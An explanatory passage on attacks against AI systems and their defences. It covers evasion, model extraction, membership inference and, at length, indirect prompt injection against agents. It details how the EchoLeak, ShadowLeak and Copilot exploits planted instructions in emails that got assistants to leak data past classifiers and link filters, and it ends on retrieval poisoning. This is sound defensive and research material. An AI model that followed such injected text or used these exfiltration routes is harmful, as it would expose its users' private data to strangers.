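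Malware is harder to alter than an image, where a pixel can change from 0.50 to 0.51 without spoiling the picture. Changing an arbitrary byte of a program may stop it running, so the attacker has to keep to changes that preserve its behaviour, such as adding data that the program never uses. Many detectors work from summary features, such as the number of system functions a program calls. An attack on those features succeeds only if someone can build a real file that has the altered values. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) sets this condition for Windows malware. Network traffic is also constrained, since a connection can't carry more packets but fewer bytes than those packets need. Two research groups found that methods designed for images produced impossible examples when applied to this kind of data.

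These constraints slow an attacker down but don't make the attack impossible. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tests attacks that use the gradient to choose which positions in a file to change and what to put there, then try several candidates and keep the best. Trying more candidates per step helped at first but soon brought diminishing returns, because the gradient already pointed to the positions that mattered. Researchers have also evaded commercial products, including a Cylance malware detector that they evaded with a universal attack, though Vassilev and colleagues class these as demonstrations rather than criminal attacks.

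In the second half of 2020, the face recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the checks it ran for US state workforce agencies. People wore masks or used deepfakes or pictures of someone else to claim unemployment benefits. This count includes only the attempts ID.me noticed, so it doesn't show how often such attempts succeed. According to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man later got fake driving licences verified through ID.me by wearing various wigs, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

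A fake face can reach an identity check by two routes, which a threat model should list separately. In a presentation attack, someone holds a photograph, a screen or a mask in front of a genuine camera. The system can look for signs of the fake, such as the flatness of paper, the glare of a screen or a lack of natural movement. In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's output with a prepared or computer-generated video, for instance by using virtual camera software. This removes many of those signs, because the fake never passes through the camera's lens. The defender has to establish that the video came from a real camera on an untampered device, which is hard when the device belongs to the attacker.

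Voice attacks follow the same pattern. A recording played into a microphone picks up the sound of the room, which is missing from synthetic speech fed straight into a call. On a data-flow diagram, a presentation attack enters at the sensor and an injection attack enters between the sensor and the model. A good test result against printed photographs and masks is no evidence that a system resists injection attacks.

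### Do real attackers compute gradients?

The wigs illustrate an objection to much of this research, which is that "real attackers don't compute gradients", as Apruzzese and colleagues argued in 2023. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues worked with people from industry and could not identify anyone who had used gradients to craft a real-world attack.

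Their best-known evidence comes from a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that collect passwords. The detector passes pages it is uncertain about to human analysts. Among 4,600 such pages, the researchers found 100 that someone had altered to evade it, using simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. This is good evidence that attackers use crude methods, but weaker evidence that they don't use refined ones, because the sample contained only pages that left the detector uncertain. If an optimised attack had made the detector classify a page as harmless with high confidence, the analysts would never have seen it.

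The objection still stands for network intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in a company's network traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to get past one. Outsiders don't have the model's parameters and generally can't query the detector. According to the paper, simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are more practical.

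Some attacks also lack a plausible motive. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases, mostly from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the non-profit MITRE. In some, the attack would not have achieved a realistic attacker's goal. In others, academics attacked a real product without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to. Smith and Ingram add that an intruder who already has access to the computers running a model can often do more with ordinary hacking, such as altering the model's parameters.

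The malware study partly addresses this. An attacker without gradients can make random changes, test each one and keep the best, which is much the same search but with more failed attempts. The tumour classifier shows that an attacker may lose little by not having gradients. Someone who can see the score can brighten each pixel in turn, and darken it instead if the score rises. After about 10,000 queries, they achieve the full shift of 1.

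The objection seems right about what attackers usually do, but it doesn't show that a system is safe from them. A team should probably test cropped logos, wigs and padded files first, because people already use them. Gradient attacks are useful for measuring the worst case. They become a realistic threat when the model, or a closely related one, is public and a single success is worth a lot of money.

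### Making a model harder to fool

Adversarial training adds evasion attacks to the training data, each with its correct label. In effect, the developer solves one optimisation problem inside another:

minimise, over the parameters, the average of [maximum of loss(f(x + δ), y) over allowed δ]

Finding the inner maximum means attacking the current model, so the training software has to repeat the attack as the model changes. If the attack takes ten gradient steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual. The resulting model resists such changes to its inputs far better, and stronger attacks during training make it more resistant. It also usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. A hospital using such a model could miss more tumours in unaltered scans, even if nobody ever tampers with one.

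Certified robustness replaces a good test record with a proof. The most scalable method, randomised smoothing, makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, and returns the answer that the model gives most often. No change shorter than the following radius can then alter the result:

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p is a cautious estimate of the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer (it must be above one half), and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The attack on the 10,000-pixel scan has length √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1, so this certificate doesn't cover it. Covering it at the same noise level would require p to be about 0.977. More noise widens the radius for a given p, but it makes the scans harder to read, which tends to lower p. The method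 runs the model many times for every answer, and some inputs get no certificate.

Formal verification proves robustness by analysing the network's calculations directly, without random sampling. It needs a lot of computing power, scales poorly to large networks and supports only some kinds of operation.

These guarantees cover only changes of a limited mathematical size. A wig or a cropped logo changes far more pixels than any certificate allows, so the best-understood defences do little against the evasion attacks recorded so far. This is one reason *A No-Defense Defense* finds most of these defences not worthwhile for intrusion detection.

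Many cheaper defences have failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned to beat the particular defence in place. Vassilev and colleagues recount how researchers used such attacks to get past ten methods of detecting altered inputs, and later to defeat 13 published defences. Several defences had only hidden the gradient, which attackers could approximate by other means. A supplier's success rate against standard attacks is therefore weak evidence of security unless somebody has also tried to break that specific product.

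Frequent retraining makes a detector harder to evade, and *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical* considers evasion especially impractical against detectors that keep changing. But retraining also gives attackers a way to poison the detector. Vassilev and colleagues describe detectors in industrial plants that retrain on data from daily operation, where an attacker can imitate faulty sensor readings until the detector accepts them as normal.

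### Inputs that exhaust a computing budget

An attacker can craft inputs that take an AI system unusually long to process, which slows it for other users or costs its owner money, even if its answers are correct. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) lists these "energy-latency" attacks among its eleven types of attack on AI and matches them to a technique that ATLAS calls "cost harvesting".

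How an input can exhaust a model depends on the model's design. An object detector may propose many overlapping boxes and then compare them in pairs to remove duplicates. Going from 100 boxes to 1,000 raises the number of pairs from 4,950 to 499,500, so an image full of false objects can take far longer to process than a normal one. A language model does another round of computation for every token it writes, so an input that leads to a very long answer, or to long reasoning before the answer, takes much more computation than a short exchange.

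Agents can be more expensive still, because the software runs the model again after each step on a context that keeps growing. If each step adds k tokens, the total number of tokens read over n steps is

k × (1 + 2 + … + n) = k × n(n + 1) / 2

If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the agent rereads everything so far, it reads 55,000 tokens in a 10-step task and 5,050,000 in a 100-step task, about 92 times as many. Storing earlier results reduces the computation needed for rereading but doesn't eliminate it. An attacker could try to prolong a task with a puzzle that has no solution, or with instructions hidden in a page the agent reads.

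An attacker could also overwhelm the analysts who check the phishing detector's uncertain pages by submitting thousands of deliberately ambiguous ones, more than they can review. Smith and Ingram list a flood of false positives as one thing an attacker may want from an AI system.

The obvious defence is to cap output length, running time, tool calls and spending per user. Caps are easy to add and they work, but they cut off some long, legitimate tasks. The team also has to decide what happens when a request reaches the cap. If a malware scanner gives up after two seconds and lets the file through, an attacker can evade it with a file that takes longer than that to scan.

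### Copying a model through its answers

Model extraction means reconstructing a model from its answers. A linear model gives itself up completely. Suppose a lender scores applicants by income and debt, in units of $10,000, with a formula that it keeps secret:

score = w₁ × income + w₂ × debt + b

An attacker who can submit any figures needs three queries.

| Income | Debt | Score returned | What the attacker learns |
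|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | b = 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 | w₁ = 8 − 5 = 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | w₂ = 3 − 5 = −2 |

Copying a linear model with n inputs takes n + 1 queries, so copying the tumour classifier would take 10,001. The attacker can then use the copy to compute the best evasion attack without sending the owner anything suspicious.

Returning less information makes this slower. Turning the score into a probability p with the standard logistic formula doesn't help, because log(p / (1 − p)) recovers the score. If the lender answers only yes or no, the attacker can start with one accepted and one rejected application and repeatedly halve the gap between them by testing the midpoint. Twenty queries narrow the location of the point where the answer flips to a millionth of the original gap. The lender's model has two inputs, so two such points determine its dividing line. The tumour classifier would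 need 10,000 points, or about 200,000 queries, which is 20 times the earlier number but still possible for software.

Nobody recovers a large language model's parameters so neatly, but a competitor may not need them. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Without the owner's permission, someone can use distillation to copy abilities that were expensive to develop.

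### The campaigns to copy Claude

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Someone copying a model may want more than its finished answers. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's prompts in the smallest campaign asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind an answer, which is valuable training material. Other prompts had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, so that the grades could guide another model's reinforcement learning. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic released a new model, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its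 traffic to the new model.

Each prompt can look ordinary on its own. One typical example asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning, as any customer might. Anthropic detected the campaigns from tens of thousands of near-identical prompts on a narrow set of skills, and from accounts that shared payment methods or acted in coordination. These prompts fit the definition of malicious data only loosely, because the model responds as the developer intended, but the attacker collects the responses at a scale and for a purpose that the developer forbids.

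Later figures were larger. In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused people linked to Alibaba of extracting Claude's responses through 28.8 million exchanges on almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, as eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports. By September, Anthropic had described five campaigns totalling nearly 200 million exchanges and attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026).

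In July, OpenAI faced a different version of the problem, in which operators accessed the record of reasoning that its models keep and users don't normally see. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes how they did this by manipulating their interactions with the models, without breaking any encryption or entering a database. Hiding part of a model's output evidently makes copying harder but doesn't rule it out.

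It is fair to question the accusations, because the companies making them compete with the accused and outsiders can't inspect the logs. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI linked part of its case to Moonshot without giving hard evidence. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back.

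The technique is common, as Tian says, but that doesn't answer the charge of using false accounts. Anthropic says it traced some traffic to named staff and matched MiniMax's timing to MiniMax's public product plans. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, has since backed the general claim and names six firms, including all four that Anthropic had accused. Large-scale copying very probably happened. It is much less clear how much the copied answers improved the other companies' models, because the number of exchanges doesn't measure that.

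### What limits on queries can do

The Alibaba figures show why a per-account limit is a weak defence. If 25,000 accounts shared 28.8 million exchanges equally over 45 days, each averaged about 26 a day, and plenty of honest customers send more. A limit strict enough to stop the campaign would have driven many of those customers away, and the operators could have opened more accounts. Just Security reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests.

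Query limits work better when attackers can't easily spread out their queries. A bank's fraud model that scores only real transactions is hard to probe 10,000 times, and a border gate that allows three attempts is even harder to probe. But query limits don't stop a transfer attack prepared entirely on another model.

For models open to the public, the defender has to link accounts to one another. The three US agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and sharing information among model developers, cloud providers and resellers. This costs money, and customers lose some privacy.

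They also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers so that the answers are less useful for training. The developer would in effect be poisoning its own output, which could work because some poisoned training data is hard to filter. But a customer whom the developer wrongly suspects would unknowingly receive worse answers, which could be dangerous if the questions concerned medicine or safety equipment.

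### Recovering the training data

A model's answers can also reveal information about the people in its training data. In the simplest such attack, membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in that data. Models are often more confident about examples they were trained on than about new ones, because training lowers the loss on those examples. The attacker submits a person's record and treats high confidence as a sign that the model was trained on it. If a model was trained only on records of an addiction clinic's patients, finding that a person's record was included reveals that they were a patient there.

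The value of the answer depends heavily on what the attacker already suspects. Suppose a test flags 60% of members and 10% of non-members. If 100 out of 10,000 candidates are members, the test flags 60 members and 990 non-members, so a flagged person has only a 5.7% chance of being a member. But if the attacker already puts the chance of membership at 50%, a flag raises it to 86%. An attack that is weak on average can therefore still expose someone the attacker already suspects is a member, such as a celebrity or a former spouse.

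Kiribuchi and colleagues distinguish several related attacks. Attribute inference fills in a missing fact about a known person, and property inference reveals something about the dataset as a whole, such as the share of patients from one region. Model inversion works backwards from outputs to inputs. For example, an attacker can adjust an image until a face recognition model identifies it with high confidence as a certain person. Smith and Ingram show recognisable faces recovered this way in 2015, and much clearer ones from 2020. An attacker may also be able to extract passages of training text that a language model has memorised.

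Returning labels without confidence scores removes the easiest clue, but honest users then get no warning when the model is unsure. Differential privacy guarantees a limit on how much any single record can influence the finished model, which the developer achieves by adding carefully measured noise during training. In its strictest form, a privacy setting of k means that seeing the model can multiply an attacker's odds that someone was in the data by at most eᵏ. With k = 1, a suspicion of 1% can rise to no more than about 2.7%. A smaller k gives stronger protection but needs more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate. Records that a developer leaves out of the training data need no such protection, so it helps to ask first whether the model needs them.

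## How does text that an AI agent reads become an instruction?

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker can attack an AI agent by leaving a plainly worded instruction in an email or web page that the agent will read, without poisoning the model's training data or searching for an input that the model gets wrong. Greshake and colleagues gave an early systematic account of this attack in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on applications they built themselves. They argued that connecting a language model to search and other tools lets attackers affect the model's users remotely, because the model then takes in text from almost anywhere.

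### One sequence of tokens

An email assistant chooses each piece of its output by computing something like this:

p(next token | developer's instructions, owner's request, stranger's email)

Everything to the right of the bar can affect the result, because it forms what *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) calls "one undifferentiated sequence of tokens". Developers insert markers to separate the owner's message from retrieved documents, and they train models to give less weight to instructions inside those documents. But the markers are tokens too, and the model's response to them is only a tendency learned in training. No separate mechanism stops a sentence in the email from changing what the model does next.

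The assistant can't ignore the email, because it has to interpret the text to summarise it. Often the owner also wants it to act on what a stranger wrote, such as by adding a meeting at the time the sender proposes. Whether a sentence is information or an order depends on what the owner wanted, and the owner rarely states that explicitly.

*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a harmless demonstration of this. The experimenters gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz as a PDF and asked for complete worked answers. One version of the file contained an extra problem that software could extract but a person reading the page couldn't see. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the hidden problem anyway. They had arguably done what the user asked, which was to answer the quiz, but whoever edited the file had changed the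 task without the user knowing.

### Why the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over

The NIST taxonomy compares this weakness to SQL injection. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison can lead engineers to choose the wrong protections.

SQL injection works when a program pastes a visitor's surname into the text of a database command. The standard fix is a parameterised query. The program sends the command first, with an empty slot for the surname, and the database works out the command's structure before it handles any surname. Whatever the visitor types can then only fill the slot, so if they type a command, the database searches for it as a surname.

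A language model has no such slot. Even if the email arrived through a separate input, the model would still have to interpret the text, and an injected instruction takes effect through that interpretation. *Why Prompt Injection is Fundamentally Different and More Dangerous Than SQL Injection* (2025), a summary of the NCSC's argument, quotes the NCSC as calling the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports the NCSC's conclusion that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated and that defenders should concentrate on reducing its impact.

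### EchoLeak, from email to leaked data

In 2025 the security company Aim Security found a way to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. The attack, known as EchoLeak, started with a single email, and the victim didn't have to click on anything. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, explains how it got past several protections in turn:

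1. The attacker emails an employee. The message contains instructions meant for the assistant but reads like advice to a human colleague, so Microsoft's injection classifier lets it through.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot an ordinary question about work. Copilot searches for relevant passages, and the results include the attacker's email as well as confidential material. All of it goes into the model's context.
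3. The model follows the email's instructions and writes sensitive information from its context into the web address of an image.
4. Copilot normally removes outside links from its answers, but this one is in a less common format that the filter misses.
5. The employee's browser loads the image automatically. A security policy limits which sites it may contact, but the address goes through a Microsoft Teams service that the policy allows, and that service passes the request on. The attacker's server receives the sensitive information as part of the requested address.

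Copilot searches with the employee's own access rights, so the attacker never has to log in or learn the employee's password. The attack is a simple case of the confused deputy problem, because the email's sender has no right to read the company's files but the assistant does.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft scored EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known use against customers. EchoLeak shows that the attack worked on a widely used product, but it isn't evidence that anyone lost data.

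*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar flaw from February 2024, also in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A phishing email made the assistant search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link as invisible characters. The user still had to click the link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, and EchoLeak later removed the need for a click by using an image.

A third case, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email carried hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that included their contents. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring its own computers and network might have had no record of the leak. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and again there is no public evidence of victims.

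### Three permissions that are dangerous together

In each of these cases the assistant could read private data, took in text from strangers and had some way to send data out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. It is useful to look for on a data-flow diagram, because removing any one of the three prevents this kind of leak. An agent that browses the web without access to its owner's accounts has no private data to reveal. An agent that reads only text its owner wrote doesn't take in instructions from strangers. If an agent can't send data out, a hidden instruction may still spoil its answer, but the data won't leak.

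The third permission is the easiest to overlook. Copilot didn't need permission to send email, because the image address carried the data out. A clickable link, a visit to a web page or a search query can do the same. When a team lists the ways data can leave its system, it should include every request to an outside server that the agent can cause, including requests that the owner's browser makes while displaying the agent's answer.

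Users can also create the combination themselves. When a user connects a mailbox to an agent that previously only browsed the web, the agent gains access to private data and to more text from strangers. The agent's developer and the mail provider may both have left that pairing out of their threat models.

Some attackers want an agent to delete files or make a payment rather than steal data. They need only a way to give text to an agent that can take those actions, so a system without the full combination can still be at risk.

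### How often attacks succeed

The most detailed figures come from system cards, the reports that developers publish on how they tested a new model. Anthropic published one for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* that September. Both cards use a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, built from attacks that people devised in a public competition. It tests agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer through its graphical interface. The attacks aim to cause serious harm, such as stealing data or making payments. Anthropic also ran tests in which attackers refined their attacks over many attempts.

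Some of the results below include extra defences. Anthropic's "probes" inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and its "auto mode" adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. The last column gives the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. For the Gray Swan benchmark, this figure is an estimated average.

| Model | Type of agent | Attempts per scenario | Defences added to the model | Success |
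|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan mix of coding, tool and computer use | 15 | None | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same mix | 15 | Any in the public version | 20.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Same mix, larger set of attacks | 15 | OpenAI's safeguards | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Coding | 200 | None | 32.5% (13 of 40) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Coding | 200 | Probes | 10% (4 of 40) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Computer use | 200 | None | 7% (1 of 14) |
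| Claude Opus 5 | Computer use | 200 | Probes | 7% (1 of 14) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browser | 10 | None | 8.5% (11 of 129) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browser | 10 | Auto mode | 0% (0 of 129) |

The Claude figures are for the model with extended reasoning. The two companies' Gray Swan results aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic used 1,130 attacks and OpenAI used 1,810. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 20.0% in Anthropic's test and 27.0% in OpenAI's. If the larger set raised every model's rate in the same proportion, Opus 5's rate would be about 2.7%. So the difference between the sets probably doesn't explain the whole gap between Opus 5 and Astra, though nobody has published a direct comparison.

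The number of attempts matters a great deal. In the coding test, only 0.56% of individual attempts against the undefended Opus 5 succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the probability of at least one success in 200 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.0056)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67

or about two-thirds. The real figure was about one-third, so the successes must have clustered in certain scenarios. The computer-use test is an extreme case. About 15 of its 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario, which means that attackers succeeded there about 7.5% of the time and nowhere else. A low average can hide one task at which the agent is fairly easy to attack, and that task might be the one a company needs it for.

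Results also don't carry over well between types of agent, so a supplier's coding result is little help in judging an agent that browses. Without added safeguards, Claude Mythos 5 followed injected instructions in 0.45% of coding attempts but 29.7% of browser attempts. Claude Sonnet 5 followed them in 0.93% of browser attempts.

Resistance to prompt injection has improved quickly. VentureBeat reports that attackers who had 200 attempts at Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 78.6% of the time on a graphical interface, and 57.1% of the time with safeguards on. The comparable figure for Opus 5, released five months later, is 7%. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported similar or better results than Opus 5 on every injection test, although it noted one weakness outside those tests. Cheaper models may lag behind. *Anthropic's new budget model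 gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers but resisted the Gray Swan attacks less well than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. When developers use Haiku as a helper to Opus, the resistance of the model that reads the untrusted text matters most.

Anthropic describes its adaptive tests as generous to the attacker, who can practise on the test scenarios and gets many attempts. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target works, and repeated failures may give them away. But the automated attacker in the coding test had practised on earlier models, so one that practised on Opus 5 itself might do better. Real attackers can also test instructions on their own account with the same product, then publish the best one where many agents will read it. A single Gray Swan attempt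 against Opus 5 succeeds 0.2% of the time. If a million agents read an instruction and followed it at that rate, about 2,000 would be compromised.

Even the 0% result has a margin of error. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, so the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is about 3/129, or 2.3%, if the scenarios are a fair sample of those attackers would choose. A different test can also find weaknesses that others miss. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of longer office tasks, is the only one known to have recorded successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it has an interest in finding such weaknesses, but the point about different tests still holds.

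Buyers often have less information than this. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers in mid-2026 and found that Google's contained no injection results and that no two developers measured the same thing.

### Teaching models to ignore injected instructions

Developers have responded in two main ways. The first is to catch an injected instruction before the model acts on it, or to make the model less likely to follow it.

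OpenAI adversarially trains its models on attacks from GPT-Red, an automated attacker it introduced in *GPT-Red* (2026), while trying to preserve their ability to finish the legitimate task. On OpenAI's own test of indirect attacks, the average success rate of a single attempt fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra, an 18-fold reduction. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, about threefold, though the two measures aren't directly comparable. GPT-Red supplied attacks for both the training and OpenAI's own test, so the Gray Swan result is probably a better guide to kinds of attack the model wasn't trained on.

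Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting, which marks or transforms untrusted text so that the model can more easily tell it apart from the user's request. Other defences look for injected instructions separately from the main model. Anthropic's probes cut the attack success rate per attempt against Opus 5 in coding from 0.56% to 0.18%. These methods work with almost any task and don't restrict what the agent may do, but they all depend on a model's judgement. An attacker can look for wording that gets past it, as the EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier.

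Training also has to cover the routes by which text reaches the model. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies the weakness in Opus 5.5 as malicious instructions in text that users paste into the conversation. The model became better at resisting instructions in web pages and tool results, but worse at resisting those in pasted text. Training for this is hard because pasted text arrives in the part of the context where the model is supposed to follow instructions. An employee who copies a stranger's email into the chat effectively moves it across a trust boundary.

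Defences against injection make an agent less useful mainly through false alarms. Many honest documents contain instructions, such as a customer's request for a refund or the steps for installing a program. An agent that treats them all as attacks will keep stopping, or will skip things its owner wanted done. Published injection results mostly report how many attacks succeeded, and a low success rate doesn't show how much legitimate work the defence blocked. A buyer should ask for both figures, ideally from the same version of the product.

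The best result in the table, auto mode's 0%, comes from blocking some of the agent's actions as well as from training and filtering. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* has a hopeful headline, but it also cites OpenAI's admission the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. The result is evidence against the stronger claim that injection must remain easy, but it doesn't refute the NCSC's argument that there is no guarantee against injection, because a test with no failures doesn't provide one.

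### Restricting what untrusted text can cause

The other response is to assume that the model will sometimes follow a hidden instruction, and to use ordinary software to limit what the model can do when it does. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL uses two models. One receives only the owner's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other extracts information from untrusted text but has no tools.

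Suppose the owner asks the email assistant to send a sales report to the address in Maria's latest email. The first model writes a program that finds the email, gets the address from it, fetches the report and sends it. The second model reads the email and returns an address. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the owner's invoices, the invoices aren't forwarded, because the program has no step for that and the model reading the email can't add one.

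The attacker could still trick the second model into returning the wrong address, so CaMeL records where every value came from and who may read it. Before sending the report, CaMeL checks that record against a security policy. If the address came from an outside email and its owner isn't allowed to read the report, CaMeL can block the message or ask the user to approve it.

CaMeL is probably the best reply to the NCSC. Like a parameterised query, it fixes the structure of the command before the untrusted data arrives. The model that reads the email is still just as easy to confuse, so David C's claim about language models stands, but the system around the model now has a boundary that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. CaMeL also fits the NCSC's advice to limit the damage.

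CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks such as handling email and bank payments, with its security guarantee in place. The same system without the defence completed 84%. CaMeL also typically used nearly three times as many tokens, and somebody has to write and maintain its policies. The guarantee covers only actions and the flow of data, so a malicious email can still cause a misleading summary. CaMeL suits tasks that the first model can plan without reading the untrusted text. It works much less well for a request such as "do whatever this customer's email asks", because the plan has to come from the untrusted text.

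Microsoft has developed a related system called FIDES. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as a way to prevent indirect injection deterministically, using fixed rules instead of a model's estimate. FIDES uses information-flow control, a decades-old security method that labels data and restricts where data with each label may go. For example, a rule could stop the agent from sending an email if an untrusted web page influenced the decision to send it.

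A simpler approach is to limit which permissions an agent has at the same time. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", proposed in October 2025, says that an agent working without human supervision should have at most two of three properties in any one session: processing untrusted input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate with the outside. A team can check a design against this rule before building anything, using a data-flow diagram and no special software.

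The rule mainly limits the most useful agents. An email assistant that answers messages has all three properties by design. The team could have it write drafts for the owner to send, restrict it to mail from known contacts, or block its access to most of the mailbox, but each change would take away something people want the assistant to do. The rule is also too loose in some cases. An agent that reads strangers' messages and can delete unimportant files has only two of the properties, but a hidden instruction could still make it delete the files.

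Many products ask a person to approve risky steps. According to Blockchain News, an OpenAI check called Safe Url detects when an agent is about to pass information from a conversation to a third party, shows the user exactly what the agent would send, and blocks the action unless the user confirms. This would interrupt the last step of an attack like ShadowLeak. But the check relies on the user reading the message, and people who approve dozens of harmless requests a day tend to stop reading them.

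It also matters whether software enforces the approval or the model decides when to ask. OpenAI includes a confirmation policy in its agents' instructions, and tested it in simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests and complicated permissions. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. GPT-6 Astra, which already made far fewer mistakes, leaked data at a rate of 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. These tests weren't mainly about hidden commands, but they suggest that a written policy adds little when a model is already fairly careful. A check in the software that sends the data would apply however careful the model was.

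Some teams split the work between two agents, one that browses the web but can't access private data and one that handles private data but can't browse. This keeps most of the usefulness, but it protects the data only if the browsing agent passes on tightly constrained results, such as a price or a date, because free text can contain a hidden instruction. Limits that apply to one session can fail in a similar way, because an agent may save a stranger's instruction to its memory during a harmless browsing session and read it later, when it has access to the owner's files.

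## How can malicious data persist in an agent's memory, documents and tools?

A hidden instruction in an email normally affects only the session in which an assistant reads that email. If the assistant saves the instruction, or someone places it in a data store that the assistant consults regularly, it may affect many later sessions without further work by the attacker.

Suppose a company's assistant answers 2,000 queries a day and fetches a certain poisoned entry for 5% of them:

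2,000 × 0.05 = 100 exposures a day

An exposure isn't yet a success, because the model may ignore the entry. If the entry changes the answer 30% of the time, it causes 30 bad answers a day, or 900 if nobody removes it for a month. In general:

bad answers = queries per day × share that fetch the entry × share of those it changes × days until removal

The entry's wording affects the second and third terms, and the defender has the most control over the last. Documents and memories usually reach the model only when they match a query. Tool descriptions and configuration files often enter the context in every session, so the second term may not limit an attacker who plants one.

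### Documents that an AI retrieves

Most retrieval systems search by meaning. An embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It does the same with the query, and the system puts the few documents whose vectors are most similar to the query's into the language model's context.

An attacker who adds a document to the store therefore has to meet two conditions. The system must fetch the document (the retrieval condition), and the document must then make the model give the attacker's answer (the generation condition). These aims can conflict, since a document that only repeats the question will probably be a close match but contains no false answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) joins two pieces of text, one for each condition. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever can use the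 question itself as the retrieval piece.

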